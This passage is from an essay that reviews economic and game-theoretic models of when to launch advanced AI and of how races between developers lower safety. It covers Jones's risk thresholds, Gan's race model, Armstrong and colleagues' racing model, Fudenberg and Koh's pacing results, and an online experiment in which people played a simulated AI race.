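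Tests would help the decision-maker, who could then adjust the plan based on the results. In the same five-year scenario, when the decision-maker is unsure how dangerous the system is, imperfect tests raise the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any policy. The accelerationist label is only partly accurate. He favours speed in the early stages, but under his basic timing model, anyone who starts from a 50% risk and expects it to fall by 10% a year should wait much longer than the year or two that Amodei wants. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, predicted in the discussion of the paper that people would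 quote its surgery metaphor in favour of speed and forget the assumptions. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

### How much risk extra growth is worth

Bostrom's calculation is mostly about medicine. The economist Charles Jones asked how much risk people should accept for the sake of wealth as well. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures well-being with a standard utility function:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

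Here *c* is consumption per person, death has a utility of zero, and *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death. The number γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the second term becomes log *c*, and utility rises without limit as people get richer. If γ is above 1, utility never exceeds *ū*.

In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate *g* and carries a chance δ of extinction. Society should keep using it until the value of a year of life rises to *g*/δ times yearly consumption. Americans currently value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the multiple is roughly six. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, society should continue until the multiple reaches ten.

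How long that takes depends on γ. With log utility, the multiple reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, a 57% rise in consumption is enough, so society should stop after four and a half years, at a cumulative extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the target multiple is five. People already value their lives more highly than that, so society shouldn't use the AI at all.

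Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, so he uses a second model to work out what one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. In some versions AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

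| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth is not worth an 8% chance of extinction, because people who are already comfortable would be risking their lives for consumption that adds little to their well-being. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way, since years of life are also what people lose to extinction or ordinary death. The promise of medicine therefore justifies a much larger risk than the promise of abundance, which features heavily in accelerationist writing but justifies only a small risk unless γ is close to 1.

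Jones notes that poorer people should accept more risk for growth, since extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom makes a similar point about the worst off, though both arguments depend on the gains reaching poor people.

In this model, caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, when Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction would destroy more that people value. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. But the 91% figure assumes that the alternative is never having AI's cures. If a safer AI could deliver the same cures ten years later, nearly all of those generations would still benefit, and there would be no reason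 to accept a risk anywhere near 91%.

The same caution applies to all of these cut-offs. Jones says it may be best to delay until further work can no longer lower the risk, and only then apply calculations like his. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found cases in which some pause is optimal.

### When speed makes the world safer

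A world without advanced AI still contains nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pandemics, so standing still is dangerous too, although Jones treats such a world as free of extinction risk. State risk is danger that builds up for as long as the world stays at one level of technology. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.2% a year, for example, the chance of at least one war is 9.5% over fifty years and 18% over a century. Transition risk is danger that comes from each step to a new level, such as training a model whose properties nobody yet knows.

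Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why faster technological progress can reduce total danger. The first concerns state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays at a dangerous level of technology. If technology will eventually make the world safe, moving twice as fast halves the time spent at each dangerous level on the way, which halves the accumulated hazard. Permanent stagnation at a dangerous level would be worse than either speed, because the danger would never end.

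The second reason is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. As consumption rises, people value extra consumption less and staying alive more, as in Jones's model. With good policy, risk may therefore rise during development and then fall, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

Transition risk changes the result. *Strategy* (2026) quotes the paper's discussion of a society that runs the same dangerous experiments sooner. The society's total transition risk stays the same unless running experiments faster makes each one more dangerous, perhaps because people have less time to learn from one before they begin the next.

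Suppose that crossing a dangerous period at the present pace adds 0.10 of hazard from state risk and 0.10 from transition risk. Suppose also that doubling the pace quadruples the yearly transition hazard, and halving the pace cuts it to a quarter. At double speed the crossing takes half as long, so state risk falls to 0.05 while transition risk rises to 0.20, for a total of 0.25. At half speed, state risk rises to 0.20 and transition risk falls to 0.05, so the total is again 0.25. The present pace, with a total of 0.20, is the safest of the three. But if state risk at the present pace were only 0.02, halving the pace would cut the total from 0.12 to 0.09.

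The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against freezing technology in general, but a much weaker one for speeding up AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result concerns a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. If AI capabilities speed up and alignment doesn't, the world reaches a dangerous level of technology sooner but doesn't reach a safe one any sooner. Buterin's d/acc would instead speed up protective technologies first.

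The link between wealth and safety is also less reliable when countries or companies are rivals. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, observed that fear of conquest can make a society spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich it is.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the distinction directly to AI. Gan writes the hazard at any moment as

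hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the state hazard of the current models, *k* is the hazard of each unit of new capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. If developers pause, the middle term drops to zero. They still face *h*, but safety researchers can go on adding to *S*, which makes every later stage safer.

In Gan's illustrative numbers, safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by 64% in a year, or about 8% in a month. A one-month pause is therefore worthwhile if the danger still ahead is more than about twelve times the danger of spending one more month at the present level. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, it only adds a month of exposure.

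The best time to pause depends on when safety researchers learn most. Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, which favours an early pause, when current models are less dangerous and more of the danger lies ahead. In Bostrom's account, safety research makes a burst of progress late in AI development, so a pause close to the end is better.

### Whose lives should count

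State risk also lets us ask Bostrom's timing question on behalf of all future people. For them, the drawback of waiting is that some other disaster might end civilisation before superintelligence arrives, not that individuals die. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed that background danger against the danger of the launch.

For a person who counts everyone, suppose the background danger is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI again falls by 10% a year. That person should launch once the AI risk falls to about 0.9%, compared with 18.6% for a person who counts only the living. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is about 38 years for the first person and 9.4 for the second, so both oppose launching in the first nine years. If it starts at 10%, the first should wait about 22 years and the second should launch now. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few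 per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would rationally accept more.

Some defenders of acceleration deny that the distant future should have this much influence. They point out that experts cannot reliably predict what a housing policy will do in twenty years, and that nobody would accept a devastating war for its supposed benefits over the next billion years. They think policy should weigh foreseeable effects, such as new medicines and higher incomes.

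Extinction may be an exception, since it is easy to predict that it would be permanent. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this point in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that governments neglect the far future mainly because they can't predict it, and that this reason doesn't apply to extinction. An accelerationist can still doubt that a delay would prevent extinction rather than postpone it.

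Another accelerationist argument is that human extinction caused by AI would be a smaller loss than extinction caused by an asteroid. An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, but an AI that killed humanity would survive and might settle other star systems. On this view, the loss would be eight billion lives, which is appalling but not astronomical, and should be weighed against the lives that AI could save.

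This works only if the AI's future would be about as valuable as ours. As with Verdon's argument, one doubt is whether AI systems would be conscious. The accelerationists answer that there is no good reason to think only biological brains can support minds that matter. Even if they are right, conscious machines might not create happy lives or anything else worth having. Under Bostrom's original reasoning, even a small doubt can justify a long delay. If there is a 1% chance that the AI's future would be worthless, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is still worth a delay of around 100,000 years. To avoid that conclusion, accelerationists have to reject calculations with such enormous stakes altogether, so they rely again on their argument about prediction.

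Another dispute is about what people alive today want. Kulveit objects that Bostrom's 2026 model counts the length and quality of their lives but ignores much of what they care about, such as their children's happiness and the survival of the world. Bostrom replies that love for children favours a later launch while love for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. His reply does not address the wish for humanity to continue.

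It is unclear how common or how strong that wish is. Another commenter cites falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked the question in its simplest form. Habryka points to climate policy and nuclear waste storage, where governments plan for decades or centuries. Bostrom answers that governments spend far more on the present population. This suggests that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but not that they are indifferent to whether those generations exist.

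Habryka's strongest objection is that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on any slim chance of living for ever. If they had, there might be nobody here now. Bostrom says he would not, all things considered, endorse the view that only existing people matter. He thinks it should be one of several views that influence the decisions of a person who is unsure about ethics, an approach known as a "moral parliament". A person who decides that way will care about the 62 million deaths a year, but will also want the risk to be well below 19% before anyone launches.

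## How a race lowers safety in formal models

Bostrom, Jones and Binder all ask when a single decision-maker should go ahead. In practice, several rival developers decide separately, and each knows that another may finish first. Since 2013, economists and other theorists have built mathematical models of such races. These models help to work out when competition makes AI more dangerous and when rivals would hold back voluntarily, but they can't predict what OpenAI or Anthropic will do.

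### The prisoner's dilemma and what it leaves out

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the usual case for racing, which it disputes, as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries can each build superintelligence or hold off. If both hold off, nothing changes. If one builds alone, it wins and the other loses. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Each country therefore does better by building, whatever the other does.

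This version leaves out that a catastrophe would also hit the winner. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, puts this in. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm of a catastrophe and *p* the chance that the first superintelligence causes one. Building alone is then worth

(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*

and holding off together is worth zero. Holding off together is better when *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%.

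*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the other to wander off. Neither country wants to build if it is sure that the other will hold off. But if its rival is going to build anyway, a country is still better off joining in, because the chance of catastrophe is the same either way and joining gives it some chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion: the shared catastrophe cancels out of the comparison, which leaves the fear of coming second as the deciding factor. Greater danger therefore doesn't stop a race by itself, but it does mean that an agreement could hold without punishments if each side can be sure that the other will hold off.

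The threshold is sensitive to how good winning would be. A commenter on the post points out that for an individual leader, superintelligence could make the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever. For such a leader, the threshold under the assumptions of Bostrom's basic case is 97%, the same figure he calculated for launching rather than never launching. Two leaders who thought this way would not be in a stag hunt at any level of danger that people seriously discuss, though a temporary agreement might still appeal to them.

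### Why a close rival lowers safety

Developers can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a capability, meaning how fast it could build AI without precautions, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

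A team that builds a working AI gets 1, and everybody gets 0 if there is a catastrophe. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks losing is as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore undercuts when

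*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*

The most safety the leader can afford is Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader took every precaution, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8, and winning that way would be worth more to it than the 0.5 it gets from losing. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of catastrophe. The follower would then have to drop to 0.2 to win, and losing is also worth 0.2, so it has nothing to gain. Both teams would prefer the leader to win with full safety, which would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower, instead of 0.4 and 0.2.

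With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 80%. Hostility also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is weak, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

Sharing the prize can lower enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added to the model a promise that the winner will give away part of any enormous profits. If the companies valued the donations as much as their own money, giving away half would cut enmity from 1 to 0.5. In the example above, that would double the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. If they valued the donations only 60% as much as their own money, safety would rise only to 0.32. Companies gain most from such a promise when the race is most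 dangerous. However, the winner would have to keep its word, and Bova and colleagues accept that it might have become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that even the smallest lead in score wins everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, vary how much a small lead improves the odds of winning, and find that races are usually more dangerous when it improves them more. By that reasoning, developers have less reason to cut corners on safety in a market where customers can switch to a better chatbot next month than in a race whose winner would dominate the world.

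### When safety rules help and when they do harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found in *To regulate or not* that when competition makes companies careless, whether safety rules should be imposed depends on how large the danger is and how far away the prize is.

In one model, companies go through many rounds of development. A company that plays SAFE pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. A company that plays UNSAFE pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has won. The first to finish takes a large prize, and companies that finish together share it. Over time, companies copy whichever strategy earns more.

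When the prize is close, companies' other earnings matter little. If earnings are scaled so that two safe companies racing each other get 1 each per round, two unsafe companies get *s*(1 − *p*) each, because they finish *s* times as fast. An unsafe company facing a safe one takes the whole prize, so it gets 2*s*(1 − *p*), and the safe one gets almost nothing.

The companies as a group do better with safety when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if it earns more than unsafe behaviour against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

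If cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Safety rules help when the risk is between these thresholds. At a risk of 60%, for example, two rivals earn 1 each if both are safe and 0.6 each if both cut corners, but a company that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 1.2, so companies abandon safety. Companies behave safely without rules when the risk is above 78%, because the danger is so great. Rules make companies worse off when the risk is below 33%, because they would all gain from going faster and running the risk.

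When the prize is far off, earnings from each round matter more, and safe companies usually do well. If the risk is also low, these companies can be too cautious, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take more chances.

"Worse off" here refers only to the companies. In this game, a disaster makes them lose their winnings but kills nobody. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which rival companies share the damage. Their results for a close prize stayed the same, but this version still left out harm to the public. Their warning against regulating at low risk is reasonable for products whose failure might be expensive, but it doesn't apply to a 30% risk of human extinction.

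The result can also depend on which companies compete with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues ran the game on networks where a few companies compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much rarer, and there was less need for rules. The AI industry as a whole may resemble these networks, but the frontier is a handful of developers that all compete with one another, which is closer to the original game.

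### When rivals restrain each other

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. Real companies can speed up or slow down when they see what a rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, modeled two companies that can react in this way and asked when they would slow down out of self-interest.

Each company chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is a full race. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a catastrophe that ends both companies' profits can occur, with hazard λ. In the simplest version, λ does not depend on how far above the threshold the more capable company is. A company's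 profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

Suppose both companies start level, exactly at the threshold. If they race, their profits grow at α − β but they face the hazard. If they pace, meaning that they rise together with the threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β) and there is no hazard. With a discount rate *r*, the two courses are worth

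pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth more when λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β).

As in the stag hunt, though, both companies can prefer this outcome and still fail to reach it. If its rival will race whatever happens, a leader that slows to the threshold's speed gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays in front. The rival's growth hurts the leader either way, so the leader slows down on its own only if λ is above (1 − *g*)α.

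In one example, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. With those numbers and a constant hazard, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table shows the value of each course when *r* is 3.

| Hazard λ | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What can be stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Only racing |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Only pacing |

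At a hazard of 0.8, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. Both can keep pacing under the threat that if either speeds up, the other will race from then on. At a hazard of 1.2, always racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

Restraint is easier when safety progresses faster, because companies give up less growth while they wait. If *g* were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and two companies facing a hazard of 0.3 could pace.

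A hazard of 0.3 is low only compared with the profits at stake. It means a 26% chance of catastrophe in each unit of time, so companies that race forever at that hazard are certain to face one eventually. They accept this because they discount the future heavily and count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about the wider harm would pace more readily.

Pacing also has to start in time. If the companies are already far above the threshold, a pause means a long wait during which the danger continues and profits don't grow. Beyond a certain distance, both companies would rather keep racing, and greater danger no longer leads them to stop.

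### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race in their model more dangerous. The table shows the chance of catastrophe, calculated with their formulas, when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
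|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A team that can see a rival just behind it has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing about its position has only a weak one, since cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins. However, when enmity is low and capability matters little, two teams that know both capabilities can be safer than two that each know only their own. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 67% when the teams know both capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own. It is still lowest, at 50%, when they know neither.

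Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that information can make rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, or harder if they learn they are close.

Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that secrecy is harmful. In one version of their model, developers use new AI models internally before releasing them, so each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A company that has agreed to pace can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices, and retaliation comes too late to remove it. A longer delay makes cheating more profitable, and if the delay is long enough, pacing collapses.

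In the example with a hazard of 0.8, companies can keep pacing only if the delay is no longer than about 0.35 units of time. That is roughly how long a company would take to double its profits by racing while its rival stood still. The length of the delay makes no difference at a hazard of 0.3, where companies race anyway, or at 1.2, where they can pace with any delay.

In an earlier model by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops cannot restart. When the danger is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If the companies cannot observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each continues in the hope that the other will stop first.

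The results on secrecy differ because Armstrong's teams can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can use it to enforce restraint. Showing developers how close their rivals are could therefore be harmful if they have no understanding to hold back, but essential if they do. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, which tests frontier models, inside the companies to track their unreleased models.

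### How many competitors are too many

In the table of Armstrong's results, five teams are always more dangerous than two. But five teams can be safer than two when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. If capabilities run from 0 to 4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

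Rivals also draw on the same limited pool of chips, money and researchers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that an industry has a fixed pool of resources, which companies divide between speed and safety. In their model, when more companies share the pool, more of it goes to speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

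They also find that once the number of companies passes a critical level, each one races even though it expects reaching artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a company that stayed out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is one answer to Sacks's dare to slow down alone.

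The critical number also determines whether restricting chips or other resources helps. Giving each company more resources always brings AI sooner. It can also make AI safer when there are few competitors, because companies spend part of the extra on safety, but it makes the outcome more dangerous when there are many. Restricting compute could therefore make AI less safe in an industry of two or three companies.

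*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), which one of these three economists published a year earlier, reaches a different conclusion. In its model, the danger comes from having at least two players, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. Whether a given level of risk-taking is stable depends only on the most reckless player. If this model is closer to the truth, merging companies until two remain would not help, and regulators should concentrate on the least careful developer. The results differ because the two models make different assumptions about what players use to compete, and nobody has shown which assumptions fit frontier AI development better.

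### How much faster a race goes

Gan tries to quantify the difference between racing and acting together. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Three companies divide their compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Compute doubles every six months. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. If they avoid one, a company that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

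Each company has to decide whether another month of delay is worthwhile. If one rule bound all three, the only loss would come from receiving the profits a month later, which Gan puts at 0.25%. The companies together would accept the delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by more than that. A company deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the required cut to 0.75%. It would also lose ground in the contest for the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. It therefore delays only if a month cuts the hazard by about 8.3%, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

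| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They decide separately, but arriving early wins nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
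| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

All of these figures are based on the assumption that 5% of compute goes to safety. If the common rule raised that share to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

The best common rule is close to a halt, with companies spending 0.06% of their compute on capability research. They still make progress because compute grows about 2,900-fold over the 69 months. Investors probably would not pay for that growth if better models were almost six years away. The rule with a 12-month limit is closer to what Amodei wants, and it lowers the risk from 75% to 47%.

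Gan also divides the extra danger between two causes, the contest for the prize and each company's disregard for the harm it does to the others. The split depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the risk under the common rule. But if companies already count all the hazard their own research adds, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other because a company that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives three times as much weight to every reason for hurrying, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap.

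### Open source, audits and slowing down alone

Accelerationists often support publishing AI research and models because it spreads power. In Gan's model, publishing also slows development. If every company immediately published its findings on capabilities, none could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each company's own research would bring its arrival forward by only a third as much as before, because three companies would be contributing to a shared frontier. Its gain from hurrying would then shrink to match the third of the hazard that it counts, and the companies would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

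Gan calls this an ideal form of open source and notes that, in reality, companies publish late, keep some research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from using what they publish. The formal model also leaves out the misuse of freely available AI models, because its hazard comes only from misalignment. The result shows that secrecy gives companies a reason to race, but not that publishing everything would be safe.

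If one company alone cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The risk would fall to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as when the rule binds everyone. If the prize is small compared with the companies' other interests, rivals instead speed up a little when one company holds back slightly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, if a company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

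Audits can make the race less dangerous without slowing it. The White House accord asks companies to accept safety controls and outside audits but leaves them free to choose their speed, so in Gan's model each company has as much to gain from hurrying as before. If audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the companies would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, companies would again speed up, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit. Gan does not model how well auditors would do their work.

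In the model, companies leave nothing for customers because serving them earns nothing, and only the final prize and survival count. This is unrealistic, since real developers need revenue to pay for their compute, which probably limits how much they would divert from customers.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

The inputs to this model are illustrative judgements, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the assumption that a safety regime would cut the risk to 40% all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model gave that result. This setup partly built in a large role for the contest, because the other motives could explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3%.

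If racing carries a lower risk of catastrophe, at 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the higher-risk case. The contest then accounts for 44% of the gap on average, so companies' disregard for the harm to others matters more.

For some inputs, no strength of contest makes companies race at the assumed speed. This happens when

- the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed;
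- the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%;
- a year's pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49%; or
- state risk makes up more than about 79% of the total.

These failures don't mean that racing would stop. In a very short period, each month at a dangerous level carries so much risk that hurrying through has its own safety benefit, and companies race even harder if the strength of the contest stays at its original value. When the risk is below 11.8%, discounting and disregard for others would push companies beyond the assumed speed even without a contest. The median AI researcher in surveys puts the risk below that threshold, at 5 to 10%, but the surveys did not ask about a full-speed race, which is presumably more dangerous than the average future.

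### Which assumptions decide the answer

In nearly all of these models, a developer keeps most of the gain from going faster while others bear part of the danger, so it takes more risk than the competitors would choose if they decided together. This follows from ordinary assumptions, even if no one is foolish or malicious. The models also leave out most of the people a catastrophe would harm. The players count only their own profits, prizes or survival, so even the "common rule" in Gan's model is only the best rule for three companies. A rule that also counted harm to the public would presumably be stricter.

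The models give different results as the danger grows. In Armstrong's model, danger comes from the teams' own corner-cutting, and a close race lowers safety until the trailing team has nothing left to gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large enough hazard makes companies restrain themselves. The difference depends on three conditions, all of which are required for optimism about voluntary pacing: developers can observe and respond to each other's moves, they believe the danger is real, and they notice it before they are far past the point of safety.

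How much better it is to win than to come second matters just as much. If second place is almost as good as first, enmity is low, competition is weak and most of these races become much safer. Competitors have reason to take large risks for a small lead when the winner takes everything. Commercial competition between American companies looks more like the first case, while many people picture a contest between the United States and China as more like the second.

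In these models, slowing down also helps only if safety improves in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances steadily whatever the companies do, and Gan assumes that safety research keeps lowering the later hazard. When Gan sets the rate of safety learning to zero, extra months only add exposure to dangerous models, and the companies would not slow down at all, whether racing or following a common rule.

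## What experiments and company conduct show about racing

Formal models can show when a developer would gain by taking less care, but not whether real people or companies take less care in that position. Researchers have begun to study this by having people, and then AI systems, play a simplified race. The safety policies that companies publish and revise are also evidence, as is how they handle models they consider dangerous.

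### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

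Only players who won or tied could lose their earnings from the race. Those who had chosen Unsafe every time lost all of them with a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, and those who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The table shows the average points a player would earn by always making the same choice, calculated from these rules, and how often people chose Unsafe after the first round.

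| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | People's unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the other. Two players who stay safe earn far more than two who don't, but a safe player with an unsafe rival earns almost nothing.

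Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results from 338 players supported neither prediction. There was more unsafe play in the 10% version, which the researchers added later, but 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. In an analysis that adjusts for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the versions is not statistically significant.

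The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. When a rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it were about 2.3 times as high, equivalent to a 70% chance rather than a 50% chance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis did not adjust for the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. Averaged over all situations, position made no clear difference to this choice.

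The experiment therefore supports the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals more strongly than the idea that the company in second place is the main danger. Even the copying is an association that Fernández Domingos and Han found after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating it as causal.

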